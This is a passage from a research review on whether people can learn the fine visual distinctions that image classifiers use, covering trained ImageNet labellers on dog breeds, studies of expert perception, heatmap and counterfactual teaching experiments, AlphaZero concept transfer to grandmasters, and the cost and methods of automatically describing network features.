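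The work began in November 2018. Three of the labellers spent three months reviewing 182,597 different predictions that 72 models made for 40,683 photographs. After a break of at least six months, all five labellers trained from mid-October to mid-December 2019.

They designed the training around the errors that people had made in 2014. Each group of classes that labellers found difficult got its own drill, in which a program told them immediately whether each answer was right. There was one drill for dogs and another just for terriers. The labellers then reviewed each other's answers and discussed what separates similar classes. The 400-page guide mentioned earlier contains what they learned and has entries for 431 classes. Much of its information about dogs came from the American Kennel Club.

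In the test, each person labelled 2,000 photographs, which took a median of 36 hours. The typical photograph took 26 seconds, but some took up to 40 minutes. Participants could consult the guide and 100 example images per class, so their scores reflect how well people do with good reference material rather than from memory.

The study doesn't give a separate score for dogs, but its other figures imply one. Half of the photographs came from the original ImageNet, with the classes equally represented, so dogs made up about 11.8% of that half. Labeller A scored 91.9% on all of these photographs and 94.2% on those without dogs. If *d* is the score on dogs, then

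0.118 × *d* + 0.882 × 94.2% = 91.9%

and *d* is about 75%. The same method gives the other figures for dogs and for the remaining living things, nearly all of them animals.

| | Dogs (118 classes) | Other living things (292) | Objects (590) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 75% | 89% | 97.0% |
| Labeller B | 78% | 94% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 80% | 97% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 84% | 94% | 98.8% |
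| Labeller E | 86% | 98% | 98.8% |
| Best model | 92% | 98% | 95.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 90% | 82.5% |

Each dog score is based on only about 118 photographs and could easily be off by several points, but the overall pattern is clear. The labellers were nearly perfect on objects, where they beat every model, but on dogs they did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50. Only ten of the 2,000 photographs fooled all five people, and nine of those showed dogs.

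The other half of the photographs came from ImageNetV2, a newer set that researchers collected in nearly the same way. On these photographs, the best model's score on dogs falls to about 86%. The labellers' average stays at about 81%, and labeller E reaches about 91%. So in 2020 the best labeller may have been as good as the best model at recognising dog breeds.

Labellers D and E, who had not taken part in the 2018 review, did best on the original ImageNet's dogs. Reviewing tens of thousands of photographs apparently gave the other three no lasting advantage with breeds, although five people are too few to be sure. All five were unusually motivated, so most people would probably learn less in nine weeks, but the researchers expected that longer training would raise their own scores.

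### Where do classifiers stand now?

Classifiers have outperformed the best of these labellers on living things since at least 2022. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) compared labeller E with two newer models on the 1,000 photographs from the original ImageNet.

| | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller E | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Vision transformer with 3 billion parameters | 97.4% | 98.1% |
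| Greedy Soups | 98.4% | 98.8% |

On the roughly 410 photographs of living things, this means about 19 errors for the person and 7 for the better model. There is no reason to think the gap has narrowed by 2026, since classifiers have continued to improve. But the comparison reused answers that labeller E gave in the winter of 2019–20, so it doesn't show what people could achieve with more study.

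Similar classes are also the main remaining difficulty for the models. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that 64% of the vision transformer's errors and 69% of the other model's were confusions between two similar ImageNet classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* examined 962 models and found that such confusions accounted for up to 88% of a model's errors on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects.

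Measuring further progress on breeds will require people who know more about dogs. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by the vision transformer, they judged that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a wrong original label. They carefully researched each photograph but noted that they were not world experts on dogs. The five labellers had a similar problem. After training, they changed existing labels on 239 of their test images because they understood the fine distinctions better.

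### Does the work grow with the number of breeds or of pairs?

If people learn breeds one at a time, twice as many breeds should take about twice as much work. If they have to learn what separates each breed from every other, the work grows much faster, because the 118 breeds form 118 × 117 / 2 = 6,903 pairs and 236 breeds would form 27,730.

Most pairs of breeds, such as the Chihuahua and the Saint Bernard, take no study to tell apart. The error analysis of 962 models provides a rough way to count the pairs that do. Its researchers grouped classes that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, and the dog breeds fall into 15 overlapping groups. The smallest contains the two kinds of corgi, and the largest contains 31 breeds, mostly small. Counting each pair that shares a group only once gives 1,401 confusable pairs, about a fifth of all pairs. By this count, a person could confuse a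 Pembroke corgi with one other breed and a Norfolk terrier with 42.

Suppose that each item takes ten minutes to learn. The total would then be:

| What a person has to learn | Items | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Each breed | 118 | 20 |
| Each confusable pair | 1,401 | 234 |
| Every pair | 6,903 | 1,151 |

The count of confusable pairs probably overstates how much a person must learn, because one cue can separate many pairs. Someone who knows that a Norfolk terrier's ears fold over can tell it apart from every terrier with upright ears. In principle, seven yes-or-no cues can give 128 breeds different descriptions, since 2⁷ = 128. The labellers' guide also had one entry per class rather than one per pair.

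But some pairs may need their own cue, as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog may. The amount people must learn should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of breeds as long as familiar cues can separate the new ones, and faster once they can't. Doubling the number of breeds would create about four times as many confusable pairs if every group doubled in size, but only about twice as many if the new breeds formed new groups. This is only a calculation, and to test it researchers would have to teach people different numbers of breeds and time how long they take.

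### Experts learn more names and features

When most people see a picture of a beagle, they call it a dog, not an animal or a beagle. Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category, and the more specific "beagle" a subordinate one. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested whether experts do the same. They recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, each with at least 10 years of experience.

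Participants had two minutes to list the features of each category. The researchers counted how many new features each more specific category added. For example, "has wings" counts for "bird" but not again for "robin". Within their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for a particular breed or species as for a basic category such as "dog" or "bird", whereas outside it they listed many more for the basic category.

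Two further experiments tested how the experts identified pictures. In their own field, they used specific names as often as general ones, and could confirm that a picture showed a beagle as quickly as they could confirm that it showed a dog. Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, call this a downward shift in recognition, in which experts recognise things at a more specific level than beginners do.

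Experts therefore have more words for each breed and recall them quickly. But the four breeds in the study were the beagle, the Doberman pinscher, the collie and the poodle, which many people can already tell apart. The lists included behaviour as well as visible parts. The study is better evidence of how experts organise what they know than of how they distinguish similar terriers.

Experts do better partly because they know where to look. Two makes of car may look the same until someone points out the badge, and after that anyone can tell them apart. A breed guide can point out an ear or a tail in the same way. People learn such a cue quickly if it is clearly visible and either present or absent, but they take longer if it varies by degree, such as how far an ear folds.

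### Do experts see the whole dog?

Experts may also learn to see how all of a dog's parts fit together. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, developed this idea from research on faces. All faces have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, so people have to recognise individuals partly by small variations in that arrangement, such as wide-set eyes combined with a low forehead. Diamond and Carey call these variations second-order relational properties.

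People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces, and Diamond and Carey suspected that this is because the variations become hard to see. If dog experts see dogs in a similar way, they should also be worse at recognising dogs in upside-down photographs.

To test this, they recruited 16 experts who had worked with dogs for an average of 31 years, and 32 students. Participants looked at photographs of Irish setters and cocker spaniels, the breeds these experts knew best. They then saw pairs of dogs of the same breed and had to say which one they had seen before. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

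| | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, dogs | 81% | 59% |
| Students, same sets of dogs | 73% | 71% |
| Everyone, faces | 88% | 65% |

The experts' accuracy fell about as much for dogs as everyone's did for faces, while the students' accuracy for dogs barely changed. In an earlier experiment, where few of the breeds matched the experts' specialities, the experts' accuracy fell only from 78% to 66%, which was not reliably different from the students' drop. A person may therefore need long experience with a particular breed, not just with dogs in general.

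With upright photographs, the experts were not reliably more accurate than the students. Diamond and Carey suggested that age had lowered the scores of the experts, who were 64 years old on average. The students probably relied on details such as a tuft of hair or the angle of a leg.

Later studies disagree about the result. *No face-like processing for objects-of-expertise in three behavioural tasks* (2007) tested dog experts who could reliably tell apart individual dogs of the breed they specialized in. The experts showed no face-like effects for dogs on any of the three tasks, one of which used upside-down photographs. But *Visual expertise with pictures of cars correlates with RT magnitude* (Rossion and Curran, 2010) found that turning pictures of cars upside down slowed responses more in people who knew more about cars.

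People may not need decades of experience before turning pictures upside down makes them much harder to recognise. *Using transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) to selectively modulate the face inversion effect* describes a 2014 experiment in which people practised sorting artificial checkerboard patterns into two categories. Afterwards, they had more trouble recognising familiar kinds of pattern when these were upside down. In some laboratory studies, people train for only 8 to 10 hours with greebles, which are invented animal-like objects, whereas the real-world experts in most studies have 5 to 30 years of experience.

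The idea that experts perceive the whole arrangement is plausible but unsettled. It is also unclear how much this matters for telling breeds apart, because Diamond and Carey tested memory for individual dogs within a breed, a finer distinction than any ImageNet requires.

### Why can't experts write it all down?

Another of Diamond and Carey's experiments suggests why descriptions leave something out. Nineteen students checked photographs of faces, houses and landscapes for named features, such as a beard, a porch or a boulder. Turning the photographs upside down slowed the students by about the same amount for all three kinds of photograph, and they made few errors.

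People can still find the nameable parts of an upside-down face, even though they have much more trouble recognising whose face it is. They seem to lose mostly information that the names of the parts don't capture. Diamond and Carey acknowledged that this evidence is indirect.

A phrase like "wide-set eyes" covers a range of distances, and what counts as wide depends on what is normal for the breed. Suppose the distance between a cocker spaniel's eyes is usually 80% of the length of its muzzle, and one dog's is 85%. An expert might notice the difference at once, but a beginner who reads "eyes slightly wide for a cocker spaniel" doesn't know what normal spacing looks like. Measurements would make the description precise, but a person has to look at many cocker spaniels to learn to see the difference.

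A network feature that responds to such a relation would be one of the visible patterns without names described earlier.

### Does learning the breeds reveal what the network uses?

A person can know the breeds well without knowing which cues a network uses. This was true of the five labellers, because they learned from their drills whether they had named the right breed but not how strongly any unit in a network responded.

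There is some evidence that people and networks use different cues. Every model in the study with the five trained labellers did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet, typically by 5 to 8 percentage points, while each labeller's score changed by no more than about one point. The models may have dropped further because they use different cues from people, or because they use the same cues but are worse at detecting them in unfamiliar photographs.

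Comparing mistakes is less conclusive. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a study in which convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to each other, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. The 2014 test suggests more overlap. The first annotator and InceptionV1 both failed on 30 of the 1,500 photographs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have both failed on only about five. Some of the 30 photographs had wrong labels or showed several objects, which would mislead anyone. Even identical mistakes wouldn't prove that a person and a network used the same cues, since they can fail on the same blurred photograph for different reasons.

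Knowing the breeds still helps in studying a network. Someone who knows that Norfolk and Norwich terriers differ in their ears can look for pairs of photographs that test whether a unit responds to that difference. But to learn what the unit detects, they would need feedback on its activations, not just on whether they named the breed correctly.

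## Can a classifier teach people the distinctions it uses?

Neural networks can help teach people some visual distinctions, though the best results so far involve one pair of categories and a few minutes of study. In one experiment, people who watched edited images of one butterfly species turning into another then identified 88% of new photographs correctly, compared with 62% for people who studied only ordinary photographs. Heatmaps have had more mixed results. They helped people predict a classifier's answers when the important parts of the two classes looked clearly different, but not when the classes were two kinds of fox.

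These experiments measure different things. People who can predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes, understand something about the classifier, but people who can label photographs correctly may have learned the categories from cues that the classifier ignores. If a classifier calls every dog on grass a Norfolk terrier, someone who notices this can predict those answers without being able to recognise a Norfolk terrier.

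### Predicting a classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most participants also saw a heatmap with each photograph they studied, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so participants had to work out a rule and apply it.

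There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers trained InceptionV1 on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the answers that participants saw were wrong, so knowing about dogs was no help.
- **Leaves.** The classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that have no reliable difference in shape. A beginner would have to notice something subtler, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
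- **Foxes.** The classifier was a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Again, half of its answers were wrong.

The study collected data from 1,150 people. Its main analyses cover the 723 who passed the quality checks, or about 30 for each type of heatmap in each task. The table shows the average accuracy over the three tests for some of the groups.

| Heatmap during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
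|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Saliency marks each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would affect the classifier's answer. SmoothGrad averages many such maps, each made after adding random noise to the photograph. Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late layer, which gives a coarser map. The unrelated heatmap marks whatever stands out to the eye. It served as a check on whether people did better simply because a heatmap made the task more engaging, and they did not.

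Grad-CAM was the most useful method for huskies and wolves, where it raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. For leaves, only Saliency, SmoothGrad and a related method called Integrated Gradients were reliably better than no heatmap. A likely reason is that a coarse patch of colour is enough to point out snow, while thin veins need a finer map. But the differences between methods were small for leaves. None of the six methods reliably helped with the foxes.

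### Why do heatmaps fail on similar classes?

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for, as with the folded-ear detector imagined earlier. Knowing where to look is enough when one picture has snow and another has grass, but not when a heatmap marks the ears of two kinds of fox.

To check this explanation, the researchers used a program to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped. In the fox photographs, the regions were very similar for every method.

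This fits the explanation, but there were only three tasks, and the ResNet-50's mistakes on foxes may follow no rule that anyone could find in 15 photographs. On the husky task, by contrast, the classifier's mistakes followed one simple rule about the background. People who saw no heatmaps also failed to improve on the fox task, scoring 58.8% on both the first and the last test. A fairer comparison would use two similar breeds and a classifier that tells them apart correctly.

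Colin and colleagues also considered whether the fox heatmaps failed because they were inaccurate. Researchers usually check a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the pixels it marks as important and measuring how far the class score falls. Faithfulness did not explain the failure. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people.

Heatmaps are also hard to learn from because they usually show the evidence for one class, while a learner needs to know what separates it from another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" Pointed ears may be good evidence for a husky, but they don't help to separate it from another breed with pointed ears. The researchers propose measuring how the gap between two class probabilities changes as a program hides more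 of the highlighted pixels. This could identify heatmaps that mark the right place for a comparison, but people would still have to see what differs there.

### Can explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation might help a person decide whether to believe a classifier, even if it doesn't teach them a rule. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 participants in 19 studies, using photographs of everyday objects and 200 bird species. The bird results are more relevant here because most people can't identify the species by themselves.

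The researchers compared four kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and shows that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoPNet matches parts of a photograph with small patches from its training images, called prototypes. ProtoTree also uses prototypes, but checks for them one at a time in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation and judged whether the classifier was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one for the correct species, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the species names in both tasks. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the classifier got right.

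| Explanation | Believed correct answers | Believed wrong answers | Picked the right species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed most of the wrong answers. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of correct answers and rejected 32.8% of wrong ones. The average of these two rates is 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

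Grad-CAM looks much better in the last column, but this is probably because its heatmaps reveal which species the classifier favours. When the classifier was wrong, participants picked the right species only 26.4% of the time. When asked which species the classifier had chosen, they were right in 53.6% of those cases. The heatmaps thus gave people some idea of what the classifier had chosen but almost no way of telling that it was wrong.

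A prototype-based classifier may also match two patches that look quite different to a person. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between people's similarity ratings and ProtoTree's. For ProtoPNet, the correlation was negative but too uncertain to interpret.

Critics dispute how fair the comparison was. ProtoTree has 511 decision points, and people found its explanations overwhelming in early trials, so the researchers asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is a property of an explanation and that removing it makes a comparison unfair. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) points out that the study hid how strongly each prototype had matched, which the classifiers use. People also vary widely when they rate something as vague as similarity. These objections affect the ranking of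 the methods more than the finding that people trusted wrong answers, which held for all four methods.

### Do more faithful explanations help?

Part-based explanations often credit one part of a bird with evidence that comes from another. In a vision transformer, attention can carry information about the wings into the list of numbers that represents the head. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) found that several existing classifiers kept more than 60% of the evidence they credited to a part after that part was covered.

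Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately, so this can't happen. They compared the importance it assigned to each part with the effect of removing that part from the photograph. The rank correlation was 0.94, versus at most 0.34 for earlier classifiers.

In their pilot study, 33 people used explanations from four methods on bird photographs, in tasks similar to those of Kim and colleagues. Each method was tested in 99 trials per task, and the classifiers were wrong in about half of them. In the table, "matched the classifier" means that the person picked the same species as the classifier.

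| Method | Picked the right species | Matched the classifier | Judged whether it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer was reliably better than PDiscoFormer at helping people pick the species, but it was not reliably better than Grad-CAM or ProtoViT. People did almost as well with ProtoViT as with IsoPartFormer, even though the correlation between the importance ProtoViT assigned to a part and the effect of removing that part was only 0.11. The older Grad-CAM heatmaps scored highest at helping people judge whether the classifier was right.

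The pilot is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, since each person had only three trials per method in each task. But like the study of huskies, leaves and foxes, it suggests that making an explanation more faithful doesn't by itself make it much more useful to people. An explanation still has to be faithful if the aim is to learn what the network does, because people could learn the wrong rule from one that is persuasive but inaccurate.

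### Choosing examples for a learner

Machine teaching turns the usual arrangement around. Instead of people choosing examples to train a program, a program chooses examples to train a person. Early work in the field, as Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, describe it, looked for the smallest set of examples that would teach a concept. In simple form, the program chooses the set *D* that minimises

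(the learner's error after studying *D*) + *λ* × (the number of examples in *D*)

where *λ* sets the cost of each extra example.

Suppose two breeds differ only in how far their ears fold, with the boundary at 40 degrees. A learner sees one example of each breed and places the boundary halfway between them. If the examples have folds of 10 and 60 degrees, the learner puts the boundary at 35 and mislabels every ear between 35 and 40. If the program picks ears at 39 and 41 degrees, those two examples are enough to teach the correct boundary.

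A real beginner is less predictable. Someone looking at the coat could learn nothing from two nearly identical ears. The program therefore needs a good model of how people learn, or some way to direct their attention, such as highlighting the ear.

The leaf task provides some evidence that highlighting works. Participants were predicting a classifier's answers, but if the classifier usually names the right plant family, this is nearly the same as learning to identify the leaves. SmoothGrad raised their accuracy from about 75% to 85%. Highlighting whatever stood out to the eye raised it only to 77%, so people benefited from seeing the regions that the classifier used. The gain is modest, perhaps because highlighting a vein doesn't show how it should look in each family.

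### Turning one species into another

A counterfactual image shows what a photograph would look like if its subject belonged to another class. It shows what changes as well as where, which addresses the main weakness of heatmaps. To teach the difference between Norfolk and Norwich terriers, a program could raise the ears in a photograph of a Norfolk without changing the rest of the dog.

DIFFusion, the method of Chiquier and colleagues, makes such images in three steps. It converts a photograph into a description *c*, a list of numbers computed by CLIP, and also records the noise from which a diffusion model can rebuild the photograph. It then shifts the description towards the other class:

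new *c* = *c* + *ω* × (average for the other class − average for the original class)

Here *ω* sets the strength of the change. Finally, the diffusion model rebuilds the photograph from the same noise but with the new description.

For a simplified example, suppose a monarch butterfly's description is (0.6, 0.2), monarchs average (0.5, 0.1), and viceroys, a very similar species, average (0.5, 0.4). The difference between the averages is (0, 0.3), so with *ω* set to 1 the new description is (0.6, 0.5). The first number, which might represent the butterfly's pose, stays the same.

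The researchers tested this on images of monarch and viceroy butterflies, and on simulated images of black holes with two kinds of gas flow. Three groups of ten students, none of whom knew the categories beforehand, studied for three minutes and then labelled 50 new images. One group saw only ordinary labelled images. The other two groups spent one minute on those and two minutes on videos in which one class turned into the other.

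| Study material | Butterflies | Black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| With videos from an older method | 62.8% | 77.2% |
| With videos from DIFFusion | 87.8% | 90.8% |

All groups had the same study time, so extra practice can't explain the gains. Video alone can't explain them either, since the older method's videos didn't help. Unlike DIFFusion, that method failed to add the dark line that crosses a viceroy's wing. People seem to have benefited from seeing the right difference on an otherwise similar butterfly.

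With ten people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The reported averages and spreads imply a gain of between 9 and 43 points for butterflies, and between 2 and 22 for black holes. The study didn't test whether people remembered the difference a week later. It also had no group that was simply told to look for a line across the butterfly's wing, and that instruction might have worked as well. The black holes are a stronger case for the method, because the differences between them, such as more even wisps of light, are harder to put into words and were not known in advance.

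Learning two categories is also much easier than learning 118 breeds. Teaching the 1,401 confusable pairs counted earlier would take 70 hours at three minutes each, though one lesson about ears could cover many of them.

### Whose distinction do people learn?

DIFFusion teaches the average difference between two sets of photographs, which may not be the difference that a particular classifier uses. The average difference can also include the background. When Chiquier and colleagues edited photographs of squirreltail, a grass from dry places, into Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the background changed more than the plant, so a student could learn to recognise the habitats rather than the grasses. Edits between dachshunds and corgis mostly changed the dogs, even though the two breeds appeared against different backgrounds.

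Researchers can learn what a classifier uses by choosing image edits according to their effect on that classifier. *DiG-IN* generates images that optimise a quantity computed from the classifier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) edits recognisable properties of an image and ranks the edits by how much they change the classifier's score. If adding snow makes a classifier label the image "husky", a person can see that the classifier relies on snow.

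Searching for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer may produce an adversarial example. An image generator that favours realistic edits makes this less likely but, as with feature visualization, can hide a faint pattern that the classifier uses.

Seeing the edits may also not be enough to understand the classifier. Colin and colleagues describe a study that used artificial images, so its researchers knew exactly which properties had biased the classifier. Counterfactual images did not help people identify these properties. This result is compatible with the butterfly study because the participants had to find a classifier's bias rather than learn the categories, and images that teach a category well can still explain a network poorly.

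### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct test of teaching people unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for concepts that people might not have and taught some of them to four grandmasters. Filan's earlier review mentioned no comparable success with Go.

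The researchers treated a concept as a direction in a layer, like the features described in this report. For each position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations and picks one. Let *z*⁺ be the network's activations at some point along the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ its activations at the same point along a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* such that

*v·z*⁺ ≥ *v·z*⁻

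at every point, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. The result is a direction that is more active when AlphaZero follows its preferred plan. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

Many of these directions will be familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers selected them in three ways:

1. They used only positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Concepts that explain such positions were probably learned late in training.
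2. They checked whether a concept could be taught to a weaker version of AlphaZero. This student had to choose the right move in less than 20% of the concept's positions before training, and then improve on new positions after studying examples. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

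Fewer than 2% of the concepts passed both of the last two steps.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and its main calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
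|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 (46%). This is encouraging, but the study describes no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have become better at guessing what kind of move AlphaZero tends to choose. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve about one time in 16. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues call the human study "preliminary".

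The results for the weaker AlphaZero are more reassuring, because that version improved much more after studying examples of a concept than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games. Having a second group of grandmasters study random positions in the same way would have shown whether the concepts mattered for people too.

### How alien were the concepts?

The concepts seem to have been new combinations of ideas the players already understood. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness in the opponent's pawns so that it can later give up its queen for less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage. Grandmasters know about weak pawns and queen sacrifices, but they rarely use a sacrifice this way. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero weighs considerations such as space and king safety differently than human players do. This resembles the earlier finding that people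 and image classifiers can use the same properties but weight them differently.

Some concepts were harder to learn. For one of them, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but chose a different move on a new puzzle afterwards. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it. They apparently saw the idea but didn't trust it enough to go against their training.

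The grandmasters were not given definitions of the concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that the concepts are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. They roughly describe one as moving pieces across the whole board. People may therefore be able to learn a network's concept from well-chosen examples even when nobody can describe it precisely, which would be useful for visual patterns that have no name.

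### Would the same approach work for photographs?

Researchers could apply much of this procedure to an image classifier. They could look for directions that separate Norfolk from Norwich terriers, keep those that help a weaker network learn the difference, and show the best examples to people who know dogs well. The teachability step would be especially useful because it could discard many muddled features before anyone studied them.

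Chess is easier to teach than image classification. A player can see every piece on the board, whereas a photograph may contain patterns too faint for people to notice. AlphaZero's calculations also show what happens after a move, so a grandmaster can see why the move is good and check the calculations. A classifier labels a photograph "terrier" without giving such reasons. The closest substitute is a counterfactual image, which shows how the label would change if the dog's ear were different.

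The learners' expertise and the time they spend also matter. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and they spent a lot of time on each puzzle. Most participants in the studies of image classifiers were online workers or students who spent a few minutes on the task. A closer equivalent to the chess study would be to teach dog-show judges a feature that a classifier uses to recognize terriers.

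None of these studies taught people to predict the activation of a single visual feature and then measured how good they could become with practice. Researchers could try this with the folded-ear detector by showing one group new photographs, asking how strongly each activates the unit, and then revealing the answer. A control group could practise on the same photographs but learn only the breeds. If the first group predicted the unit's activation on new dogs better than the control group, and still did a week later, its members would have learned something about the network that they couldn't have learned from the breeds alone.

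## Can AI systems explain features that people cannot?

AI systems can describe thousands of features quickly and cheaply, but so far they explain fine distinctions poorly. In the November 2026 test described earlier, which used similar bird and car photographs, an OpenAI model was right 59–63% of the time when it had only a written description of a feature, and 69–75% of the time when it had the most informative set of pictures instead. Even an accurate description may be of little use to a reader who can't see the pattern it describes.

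### What it costs to ask people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing InceptionV1 with people would cost $25,000, for about 7,000 units and more than 200,000 responses. That is about $3.60 per unit. At that rate, testing an SAE with 8,192 features, which covers only one layer of one model, would cost about $29,000. Anthropic has found more than 30 million features in a single language model, and testing them would cost over $100 million.

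In these tests, people see example photographs. Checking a written description can cost much more, because someone has to decide whether it applies to each photograph. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $600 per description, with three people judging each photograph.

Earlier studies saved money by testing descriptions only on the photographs that activate a unit most. This favours overly broad descriptions. Suppose that a unit has an activation of 1 for Norfolk terriers and 0 for everything else, and that out of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show dogs and 10 of those show Norfolk terriers. "Dog" and "Norfolk terrier" both fit the unit's top photographs perfectly. But across all 10,000 photographs, the correlation with the unit's activation is 1 for "Norfolk terrier" and only 0.09 for "dog".

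Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured this correlation, and found two ways to make the measurement cheaper. A random sample of 100 photographs would usually contain no Norfolk terriers, so they used SigLIP to pick the photographs likely to matter most. They also corrected for mistakes, since their raters were wrong about 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If a concept appears in 1% of photographs and all three raters say it is present, they have about a 75% chance of being right. If only two say so, the chance is about 6%, but a majority vote would count both cases as "yes".

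Together, these changes reduced the cost of the study from $108,000 to $720, or from $600 to $4 per description. The changes don't help with concepts that the raters can't recognise. Most people couldn't tell whether a photograph shows a Norfolk or a Norwich terrier, and if everyone makes the same mistake, combining their answers won't remove it.

### From fixed vocabularies to experiments

*Network Dissection* was perhaps the first method to name units automatically. It uses photographs in which people have outlined and labelled objects, parts and textures. For each label, a program compares the outlined area with the area where the unit is active:

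score = area covered by both / area covered by either

If a unit is active over 50 pixels, an ear covers 40 and they share 30, together they cover 60 pixels and the score is 30/60 = 0.5. The unit gets the label with the highest score. If the annotators marked ears but not folded ears, a unit that responds to folded ears can at best be labeled "ear".

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for outlines. CLIP can score how well any phrase matches any photograph, so a program can look for the phrase whose scores rise and fall with a unit's activation. This method labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes. Anyone can add a phrase such as "folded ear" to the list, but someone has to think of it, and CLIP has to recognise folded ears.

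MILAN, published by Hernandez and colleagues in 2022, writes its own descriptions. It looks for the description *d* with the highest value of

log [P(*d* given the active regions) / P(*d*)]

where P is a probability. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, while "folded ear" has 0.02 and 0.001. The ratios are 2 and 20, so MILAN prefers "folded ear" even though "dog" is the likelier description. It learned to write from descriptions by people, so it is unlikely to name a pattern that those people overlooked.

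Later methods use general-purpose language models. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) has a language model combine several descriptions, then uses synthetic images to choose the final label. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that directly summarising a feature's top examples often fails, especially for images. It instead identifies the concept in each example before summarising them.

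*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, a language model that runs experiments. It can look up the photographs that activate a unit most, generate or edit images, and measure how the unit responds. To test the ear detector imagined earlier, it could edit a photograph of a Norfolk terrier so that the ears stand upright, then check whether the activation falls. The test works only if the image editor draws the ears correctly.

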